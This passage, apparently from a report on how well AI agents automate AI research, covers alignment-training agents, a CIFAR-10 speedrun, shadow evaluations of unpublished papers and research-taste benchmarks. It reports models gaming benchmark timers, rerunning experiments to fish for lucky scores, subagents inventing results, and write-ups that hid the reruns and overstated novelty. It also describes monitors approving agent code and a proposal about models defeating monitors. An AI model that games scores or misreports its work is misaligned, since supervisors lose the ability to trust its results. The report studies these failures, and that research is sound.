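A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark where 1 is a perfect score has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five benchmarks, found by multiplying the n shares together and taking the nth root. Hypothetical shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't succeed by improving two benchmarks and neglecting the third.

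### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and Chen and colleagues then ran the training for them. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

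Running five agents for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130, not counting the chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

But the researchers submitted one design without seeing a score and could not revise it, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150. RE-Bench had shown how much people gain from working with feedback, which they did not get in this study. The human ideas were also easy to beat on three of the seven failures, where none both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues see the result as a case for dividing the work rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the benchmarks and refine what the agents find.

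In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. Good intuition about where to start evidently made little difference once the agents could try many variations, at least when the intuition came from these researchers. People at leading laboratories, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

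Some of what seems to replace intuition in the agents' work may be other people's intuition, which the agents picked up from papers. In 98% of their methods for sycophancy, the agents trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. A single run is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the other findings.

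### How well the methods held up

The best of 150 methods may score well by luck, and only a new test can show whether its gain is real. Suppose that none of the methods has any effect and that the measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten will look about 3 points better than it is, and the best of 150 about 5 points better.

Chen and colleagues ran several tests of whether the agents' gains generalised. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a third test, another model invented conversations designed to bring out the bad behaviour, and the trained models did better in almost every comparison. However, when an agent had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise. Somebody therefore has to choose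 several good measures before the search begins. In this study people chose them, partly by reading examples and answers by hand.

The methods weakened instruction following, which the headline result understates. Scores on a test of this ability fell for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The check on general abilities allowed these drops because its samples were too small to reject any drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. An agent that optimises a score has no reason to protect anything that the score and the checks don't cover.

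In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures. The released version, with the full training, scores 72%. The agent came close to an experienced team's result on the measure it was trying to improve, but Anthropic's training also has to achieve many things that the audit does not cover.

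### A speed record on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small pictures for training and testing image classifiers. Enthusiasts compete to train a network to 94% accuracy on it in the shortest time on a single chip. The record stood at 1.98 seconds in July 2026, when researchers asked Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to beat it. Each model had five runs of up to 100 million tokens and no internet access.

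Fable 5 cut the time to 1.83 seconds, a 7.6% improvement. Its main idea was to start training on shrunken images, which take less time to process, and switch to full-size ones later. People had long used this trick on larger images, but none of the public record attempts on CIFAR-10 had used it. Fable 5 used some form of it in four of its five runs.

The other two models could not improve on the record. When the researchers started them from an older solution that took 2.59 seconds, the models made it faster, mostly by shortening the training and adjusting its settings. Both had considered shrinking the pictures. In one run, Opus 4.8 listed the idea but never tried it because it wrongly recalled that the existing solution already did this. A single small trial would have corrected the mistake. All three models had the same large budget, so the difference in their results came from which ideas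 they chose to test.

All three also tried to exploit loopholes in the timing, Fable 5 most persistently. It moved preparatory work to before the clock started and had the program wait 60 seconds so the chip would cool and run faster. It also submitted identical code repeatedly to try to get a faster machine, and one run did this for about 60 rounds without achieving any real speedup. Measured by the timer, Fable 5 improved on the record by about 22%, roughly three times the improvement that remained in its best run after the researchers removed the tricks. The tricks tended to begin after the model had finished its legitimate work and received an automatic message to keep going.

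Anthropic saw the same habit in Claude Mythos Preview. Asked to speed up some code, the model reran an unchanged program in most of about 160 further experiments and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. Cheating was rarer among the alignment agents: Chen and colleagues confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, and most of these were also reruns in the hope of a higher score. Those agents could not touch the scoring program, and the monitors had to approve their code before it ran, which probably explains much of the difference. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that a monitor caught.

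Fast feedback is therefore useful only if someone checks that the score is valid. Checking also takes skill, and perhaps some local knowledge, because a person who knows how a laboratory's timers and data work is more likely to notice when a result is implausibly good.

### What many cheap trials can replace

An experienced researcher might look at 200 possible changes and pick ten to try. An agent with a fast score can skip much of that choice. How many trials it needs depends on how good the researcher's intuition is. If each trial has a chance *p* of working, then after *n* independent trials:

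chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each idea the researcher tries has a 20% chance of working. Ten ideas then give an 89% chance of at least one success. An agent with no intuition for the problem, whose ideas each have a 2% chance of working, needs about 110 trials for the same chance. If a trial takes an hour, five agents working in parallel can make up for this tenfold difference in judgement in 22 hours.

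The alignment study shows the same pattern, though less strongly. If the agents tried 150 methods at an even pace over 48 hours, they had tried about 20 by the time they overtook the best of roughly four human ideas. They needed relatively few attempts, presumably because they had already learned from the literature which kinds of method tend to work.

Running many experiments can replace skill at ranking ideas, but only if the right idea is among those tried. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had enough budget for a great many experiments and used it to adjust settings. METR (2026) has sorted record-setting ideas from a similar contest, the NanoGPT speedrun for training a small language model, on a scale from "shallow" to "breakthrough". Changing a setting is shallow. One breakthrough is Muon, a new way of adjusting the weights during training that developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2.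 Prime Intellect, a company that has run 18 models on a version of the speedrun for up to eight days each, found in earlier experiments that agents struggled to come up with new ideas, and suspected that they paid too much attention to existing solutions.

### When a trial is slow or expensive

The same arithmetic favours the researcher when experiments take longer. If each trial takes a week on a cluster that can run only one at a time, the researcher's ten picks take ten weeks and the agent's 110 take more than two years. By then the question will probably no longer matter. Judgement about what to try is most useful when trials are scarce, because a model that lacks it can't compensate by running more of them.

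Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could try so many ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. More serious failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure them. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict the outcomes of experiments, as researchers now do by intuition, so that agents use long experiments to test the most promising ideas.

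One way out is to run small experiments and apply the lessons to large models, but this works only if small results predict large ones. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, the efficiency gains from new algorithms grow as models use more computing power, so small trials can miss the ideas that matter most. Suppose one change saves 3% of the cost of training at any size, while another saves 1% for a small model and 15% for a large one. An agent that experiments only on small models will keep the wrong one, however many trials it runs. Muon came from a small contest and did succeed at scale, but Anthropic notes that promising ideas still have to be tested in larger runs, so computing power limits progress.

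Even small trials cost money, and METR has proposed a measure that compares what agents and people spend to make the same progress, including labour, computing power and the cost of running the AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the early results on the NanoGPT speedrun as underwhelming, though newer models may do better. METR (2026) also warns that published accounts of AI contributions to such problems over-represent successes, so it is hard to generalise from them.

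In a test that Anthropic reported, outside evaluators gave Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five main insights, work that would have taken an experienced engineer several days to a week. The evaluators blamed the missed insight on a tight time limit combined with poor judgement about the quality of the model's own ideas, too little testing of hypotheses and overconfident conclusions. With more time, further trials might have made up for the poor judgement. This problem had a clear score and fast feedback, so the same weakness would probably show sooner in research with slower feedback.

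A direct experiment would give agents and researchers the same scored problem, the same literature and the same number of trials, first ten and then 150. Both sides would see the result of each trial before choosing the next. If the researchers scored higher with ten trials and the agents caught up with 150, the extra trials would be making up for weaker judgement. Including both insiders and equally skilled outsiders, as in the comparison proposed for debugging, would show whether that judgement depends on experience in the particular laboratory. Any advantage from knowing what the laboratory had already tried should be largest with only ten trials.

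## Designing experiments and interpreting results: agents given the questions of unpublished papers

An agent trying to speed up a program gets a score after every attempt, but most research questions have no such score. The researcher has to decide what evidence would settle the question and whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the test was too weak to show anything. Owen's interviewees expected interpreting results to be harder for AI than coding, and they were unsure about experiment design. They had little evidence to check these views against, because such work is hard to grade.

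Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences and reported the reviewers' decisions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) considers this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances, and because human reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have failed a second round of review.

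### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues turned instead to people who had already spent months on a question. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the same question as a finished but unpublished study:

1. The study's authors write down its central question, with some background but no hints about which approach might work.
2. An agent receives the question, a computer with internet access, a budget and a deadline. Its goal is a paper good enough for NeurIPS.
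3. The agent reads the literature, chooses hypotheses, runs experiments and writes the paper. It collects reviews from AI tools along the way and revises its drafts.
4. The study's authors review the agent's paper on a conference form, with an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agent can't look up the authors' findings or remember them from training, because nobody has published them.

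Kirgis and colleagues did this for two NeurIPS 2026 submissions. They used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. For each paper, the agent had $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional computing credits, and six days, including a one-day extension. It could check its spending and remaining time at any point, and could hand work to subagents, which are separate sessions of the model with their own context. One subagent saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a conference referee. The agent was also told to use three outside AI reviewing tools. People intervened three times, to repair a fault in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline and to ask for a more readable text.

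The first question was whether a language model's personas, its stable patterns of behaviour, can be measured and controlled as positions in a "trait space" by changing the model's weights. The second was how to build an alarm for TabPFN and similar networks, which make predictions from tables of data. These networks become less accurate when new data differ from the examples they work from, and users may not notice because the correct answers arrive late or never. The alarm must go off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly, for example when someone rescales a column.

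Neither question depends on one laboratory's code or private data, and the agent could read the published work the authors had started from. It lacked only what the authors had learned from months of work on the question. The study therefore mainly tests how much that experience matters and gives little evidence about knowledge of a particular workplace.

### Two rejections

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper.

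| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

For the personas paper, the agent picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and trained open models to show them. It measured success mainly by counting words from a list for each trait, which Africa called weak and potentially circular. A model trained on text full of cheerful words may use more of them without having changed in any deeper way. The agent also found that its method worked no better than activation steering, an existing technique that adjusts a model's internal activity, when both had the same capacity. Africa could not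 see what problem the new method solved.

In the TabPFN study, the agent tested several signals from inside the network, found that none made a good alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy, although in Nguyen's own experience these particular signals don't work. The experimental results were probably right, but the agent generalized too far from them. The agent also proposed a simpler alarm, which beat two published methods on artificial data. On real data, the alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5.

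Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa thought one minor result, that a model could take on the style of misaligned text without starting to misbehave, was significant. The agents also did all the engineering, including debugging crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and writing code that reproduced every result in their papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

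The agents therefore started from roughly the same point as the authors and fell behind once the first results came in. A lack of background knowledge probably doesn't explain why they fell behind.

### Five failures in the logs

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures.

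| Failure | Example | Would months on the project have prevented it? | Would better documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what good research requires | Dropping ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data | Partly | Partly |
| Uncreative response to criticism | Adding caveats in reply to fundamental objections | Probably not | No, the criticism was already in writing |
| Failure to backtrack | Giving up the most ambitious goal within ten hours and never starting afresh | Unclear | Probably not |
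| Poor sense of resources | Finishing with more than half of the model budget unspent | Probably, after a few projects | Partly |
| Instruction drift | Exceeding the nine-page limit | Probably not | No, the limit was already in writing |

Small tests can easily reject a good idea. Suppose a new method beats the old one on 60% of datasets. In a test on ten datasets, it has a 37% chance of winning on no more than half of them. With 100 datasets, the chance is about 3%. Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so hasty tests eliminated the best ideas first. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five hours.

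An experienced researcher from any laboratory would know that such tests settle little, so this is mostly a general weakness. Time on the project might have helped the agent bring out misaligned behaviour. Africa thought it had failed to do so largely because its training texts were small and poorly justified, and that such behaviour is "finicky to elicit" anyway. Someone who had worked on the problem for a few months would have learned this, but a sentence in the instructions could also have conveyed it.

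The agents' response to criticism is the clearest case of a general weakness, because they already had most of the criticism they needed. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it described the personas agent's traits as "hand-picked", as Africa later did. The agents responded by qualifying their claims until they claimed very little. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a lenient tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against trusting that tool alone. Better reviews might have helped a little, since the AI reviewers listed the most serious faults among many minor ones.

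A researcher who is stuck can also start again. The agents could easily have done this by giving the question to a subagent without the failed attempts in its context, but they rarely did. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the agents had to produce a paper, which may have encouraged the negative result on TabPFN. The coauthors disagree about whether the underlying cause is a lack of creativity or "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agent could not abandon an early conclusion. If lock-in comes from a context full of the agent's own earlier reasoning, more months on the project could make it worse.

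The remaining two failures look easier to repair. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents trained on human writing don't realise how much they can do in a few hours, such as editing a paper hundreds of times. People learn how long their work takes by doing it, and a frozen model could learn much the same thing from notes on earlier projects. This lesson would be useful in any laboratory. The agents also acknowledged their instructions early in the run but lost track of them as the scaffold condensed their context. A simple program could have checked the page count.

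Whenever the fault in OpenClaw crashed a session, the agent restarted with its files and a short summary but lost the rest of its context. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, yet Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of the papers or the kinds of failure. Two runs on different questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that forgetting the details of the project was not the main problem.

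Trehan and Chopra (2026) had already run into some of the same difficulties in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, where they had six agents work in sequence to produce machine learning papers. Three of the four attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. Recurring problems included falling back on defaults from the training data, drifting from the planned implementation, and trouble with memory and context.

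### A second model and stricter rules

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the scaffold was to blame. This setup reloaded the instructions at every turn. If the agent stopped while it still had time and money, another copy of the model reviewed its paper and the work resumed.

The agent then made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little for a large test of the best one and only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. It did improve on the first agent, Opus 4.8, by finding a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings. Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

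Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, reports that Cong Lu still thinks the scaffold had too few guardrails. Lu, who helped create a paper-writing system called the AI Scientist, believes a stricter scaffold would easily solve some of the problems. Kirgis and colleagues had tried one such rule, which barred the agent from writing the paper during the first 48 hours, but a subagent could waive it if it judged the exploration sufficient. They also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after some pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the research agents had done with their hypotheses.

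If Lu is right, written rules could supply some of the judgement that the agents lacked. For example, a laboratory could require an agent to test an idea on at least 50 datasets before dropping it. The laboratory could put such rules in a frozen model's context for each project. The rules would prevent hasty rejections, but the agent would still have to work out what to try next.

### Objections to the study

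Africa and Nguyen had each spent months answering their question in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the paper they were reviewing. Either fact could have lowered the scores they gave. Africa's notes contain a sign of this, a remark marked as unsuitable for a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper".

Kirgis and colleagues accept that this arrangement is not ideal, but reply that both papers were unambiguously poor. They have released the reviews and much of the agents' work so that other experts can judge. They also see the reviewers' long involvement as an advantage, because an ordinary reviewer with only a few hours might not be able to tell whether a finding is correct and new.

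Much of the criticism holds whichever approach a reviewer prefers. NeurIPS would have rejected both papers for their length alone, and a few failed attempts don't prove that something is impossible. The AI reviewers had no rival study to defend, and they raised many of the same points. Their verdicts are less informative than their comments because both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether these tools would have accepted a good one.

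Kirgis and colleagues also disclose a possible bias. Some of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs.

No human newcomer was given six days to try the same questions, which is a bigger problem for judging what the agents lacked. The original authors took much longer and used far more computing. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the agents left resources unused, and that the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data. This is good evidence that the agents could have done better in the time they had. But a capable researcher new to the topic might also have failed to write an acceptable paper in six days.

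It is also unclear how much of AI development consists of open-ended questions like these. Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress on work with a clear score, such as making systems more efficient, but they think the rest could hold back the overall pace. They cite Amdahl's law, which in this case gives:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (share not sped up + share sped up ÷ speedup of that share)

If open-ended work were 20% of the total, and AI left it unchanged but made the rest 100 times faster, the whole would be only about 4.8 times faster. If open-ended work were 2% of the total, the whole would be about 34 times faster.

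Both models in the study now have stronger successors, so the two rejections may understate what the best models can do today. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval has a clear score but requires a new idea. The agent has to invent a post-training method, a way of training a language model further after its main training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The evaluation compares the agent's method with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

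Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). This computing time cost thousands of dollars. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Owen and Bye report the results as a share of SDPO's improvement over an existing baseline.

Sol's method reached 35% on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only changes within the scope of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even this gain by copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may be part of the reason.

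The task did not require knowledge of any particular laboratory, so the shortfall looks like a general weakness in finding and testing ideas. The size of that weakness by human standards is harder to judge, because the researchers who invented SDPO may have needed months and many failed attempts, and no other people tried the same task with 3,000 GPU-hours. The task also covered only one invention, and another might have been easier to match.

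### Write-ups that oversell the results

When they failed to make progress, both models reran almost identical training runs and kept the better scores. Agents working on scored tasks had done the same. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention any.

Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye did not consider the statements directly false, but a supervisor who relied on them would have believed that the methods were original and effective.

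More time on the project would probably not have prevented this, because the transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. A written rule to report every run might help, but the agents in the Kirgis study ignored several clear rules. The fault is general, and it makes delegating research less valuable because a person has to check all of the agent's results.

Opus 4.8 behaved better in the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. Its subagents invented or misreported results in five cases, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. Opus 4.8 may have behaved better partly because it had no single score to raise. It still claimed far too much when it presented a few failed signals as a proof of impossibility.

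Unreliable write-ups are also common outside AI research. *Into the Unknown* (Kim et al., 2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to papers in the computational and physical sciences. Nine agents each attempted 15 papers, and GPT-6 Astra graded the results against criteria that scientists had verified. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examines wrongly attributed numbers in the agents' papers, reports that only 21 of the 135 passed the first of three grading stages. This stage checks, among other things, whether the reported figures match the recorded outputs and whether the code does what the paper describes. None passed all three. The standard is strict, since a paper fails a stage if it misses even one criterion that counts.

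### Knowing a method and making it work

By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Their results show how well they could implement a method they already knew, but not whether they would have invented it.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of all the models by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO as its source, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Neither model matched the original paper's score. Owen and Bye then gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, but its score was also lower than the paper's.

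This is close to a direct test of whether a good document can replace experience. Astra's score suggests that knowing the idea helped but was not enough. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

The paper may have left out settings and small adjustments that the inventors had learned by running the method, a problem similar to the one Collins's laser builders had with written sources. If so, the inventors' notes and code might have closed much of the gap, and a frozen model working inside their laboratory would have had both.

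The other likely cause is poor experimental judgement. Fable 5.1 had good reason to believe that SDPO worked, so several bad results should have made it suspect a mistake in its own implementation. It dropped the method instead, which resembles the hasty rejections in the shadow evaluations. A skilled outsider with the same paper and computing budget would probably have looked for the mistake first, but without that comparison it is hard to say how far they would have got.

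### A problem that needed little local knowledge

Outside evaluators gave Claude Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem, and the model showed some of the same weaknesses under easier conditions. It found four of the five main insights, and Anthropic reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 found only two. Neither model had worked on the problem before, so the improvement is a sign of better general ability. The estimate of how long an engineer would need is based on people who tried a simplified version, because no person attempted the full problem.

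The problem depended little on other codebases, infrastructure or earlier research, so missing local knowledge is a poor explanation for the flaws the evaluators saw in the model's judgement and testing. However, the time limit may explain some of the missing tests.

Anthropic's examples of mistakes in everyday use are more mixed. An employee asked Mythos Preview for a tutorial on adapting code optimisations to a different chip, but the tutorial's central argument was irrelevant because the production models used another solution. This was a local fact, but the model could have looked it up. Later in the session, it mistook a training run's target for the progress so far and announced that the run had finished. The loss was also too high for a finished run, which should have made a careful researcher at any laboratory suspicious.

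In another session, a user asked whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. The model said yes, then changed its answer to no because it remembered an outdated rule from the documentation. The user then asked it to run a test, which confirmed its first answer. Either up-to-date documentation in its context or a habit of running a quick test before answering would have prevented the mistake.

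Anthropic has had several employees working full-time on such problems for months, and it does not believe that more persistent feedback or better ways of drawing out the model's abilities would generally solve them. It judged that the later Claude Mythos 5 was still well below its human engineers at automated AI research, and METR's testing was consistent with this. If persistent feedback doesn't teach a model to check its claims, months of working with the same colleagues may not either, unless the model has a better way of learning from them.

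## Choosing what to work on: models and researchers judge proposals

A laboratory usually has more ideas than it can test, so somebody has to choose among them before seeing any results. A bad choice can waste months, compared with perhaps a few days for a badly designed experiment. The choice also matters more as agents take over the work that follows it. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that research agents without a reliable way to screen ideas first may carry out flawed plans on a larger scale.

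Research taste is hard to measure because nobody learns how the rejected projects would have turned out. Studies therefore use a substitute for the right answer, such as expert preferences, experimental results or citation counts. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### How TASTE was built

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. They modelled the proposals on projects from Anthropic's Fellows Program, in which one or two researchers spend four months on a safety question. The work had five steps:

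1. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals by full-time researchers and worked out questions that might have prompted them. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own and kept 45.
2. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering reduced these to three.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Four of them read each set of three and recorded how confident they were.
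4. The four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each researcher could then revise the scores.
5. Baig and colleagues kept two proposals as a test item if one researcher felt strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They let no proposal appear more than ten times.

This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The right answer for each pair is the preference of the one confident researcher.

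One proposal was to test whether a model trying to defeat its monitors benefits from observing side effects of the monitoring software, such as delays. The experiment would compare attacks by a model that knows only the rules, a model that has also seen records of earlier sessions, and a model that knows the exact settings. If even the exact settings don't help, the side effects don't matter for that kind of attack. A judge has to decide whether this is worth knowing and whether the experiment would show it.

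The scores also give some idea of how good models are at writing proposals. The proposals had been heavily filtered before they were rated. About half of the ratings were at least 3, the level of an idea a research fellow might suggest over lunch, but only 2% were a 5.

### Where the human figure comes from

Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%. To get this figure, they compared each right answer with the scores of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, who had not discussed it with the researcher behind that answer. When both proposals answered the same question, these two had read both. But 74 of the 92 proposal pairs combine proposals for different questions, and often no suitable researcher had read both. In those cases, Baig and colleagues used one outside score for each proposal, sometimes from different people.

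If the confident researcher gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2, outside scores of 3 for A and 2 for B would count as agreement, and 2 for A and 3 for B as disagreement. The estimate leaves out ties, such as outside scores of 3 for both. Seven pairs were tied, so the 77% is based on the other 85.

Baig and colleagues think the method slightly underestimates agreement, because people use the scale differently. The figure also depends on which pairs they removed to stop a few proposals from dominating the test. Other choices would have given a figure from 70% to 82%.

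Experts agree this often only on the clearest cases. For proposals that answered the same question, agreement between researchers in different discussion pairs was much lower without the filters:

| Judgements included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
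| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% (18 comparisons) |

Discussion alone did not bring the experts closer to agreement. It seems to have helped only when they ended up strongly confident, which happened in less than a fifth of the comparisons. On most choices, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. If the same is true in laboratories, replacing a researcher's judgement with a model's would do little harm on close calls, but it would do harm where the model missed a large difference that a confident expert can see.

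Three researchers also supplied the answers for 79 of the 92 pairs, and one of them supplied 38. Other researchers usually agreed with their preferences, but a model's score still largely measures how well it predicts what those three prefer.

### What the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored between about 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 came first, and none of the others differed reliably from guessing. With only 92 pairs, even Fable 5's score is weak evidence of taste. The standard deviation for a model that guesses is:

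√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

If 19 people tossed coins for their answers, the best of them would score about 60% on average.

There is some further evidence that Fable 5's result was not just luck. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored proposals one at a time. None of the other four models in this comparison improved in both formats. But all these results come from the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent.

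Newer models did not reliably do better than older ones. The 19 models came out within about a year of each other, and even the scores of later models such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Models improved rapidly at coding and mathematics over that time, but they evidently did not get much better at predicting these experts' preferences. The test could have missed a small improvement, since a model with a true accuracy of 57% would still score 50% or less about one time in ten.

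Some of the models' errors have little to do with taste. The instructions told human judges to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, because all the proposals answered it well enough. The models got the same instructions but still gave this too much weight. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, or about three more correct answers, on the 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

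A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor the model, Fable 5, had enough time to think. The researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. Fable 5 wrote relatively little and could not search the web. A laboratory would spend far longer judging a proposal for a four-month project, and a model that could look up earlier work might do better too.

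### Predicting results instead of opinions

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas in each pair had the same aim, such as getting a model to ignore its safety training, and the right answers came from experimental results in conference papers. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the original model's training data ended.

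| Who predicted | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | All pairs | 77% |
| OpenAI's o3 without this training | All pairs | About chance |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | Language-processing pairs used to test people | 64.4% |
| 25 human experts | Language-processing pairs used to test people | 48.9% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | Unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

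The human experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at predicting which of two methods would work, while TASTE treats experts' judgments as the right answers. A model could therefore match the experts perfectly on TASTE and still be unable to make that prediction. But Wen and colleagues paired ideas that had the same goal, and published papers rarely feature hopeless methods, so the easy cases were probably missing. The judges in TASTE could also reject a proposal because its question didn't matter, which no benchmark result would show.

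In two studies led by Chenglei Si, models' research ideas lost their lead over human ideas once both were carried out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), language-processing researchers reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and rated the models' ideas as more novel. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the finished projects. Scores fell significantly more for the models' ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many measures.

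The reviewers had presumably missed practical problems that became obvious during the work. This is a reason to judge ideas by their outcomes, but outcomes are an imperfect measure too. A good idea can fail because someone implemented it badly, as may have happened when the agents gave up on methods after a few small trials. Benchmarks also reward the improvements that are easiest to measure.

Citations are a third possibility. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, rank papers by how quickly they gather citations:

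citation velocity = change in total citations ÷ change in time

They fit a straight line to each paper's citation count and use its slope, which they consider a decent sign of how much the paper helped the rest of the field. The measure requires no experts. It favours improvements in algorithms and efficiency that many other researchers can use, and presumably also fashionable subjects and well-known authors. It misses methods that companies keep secret.

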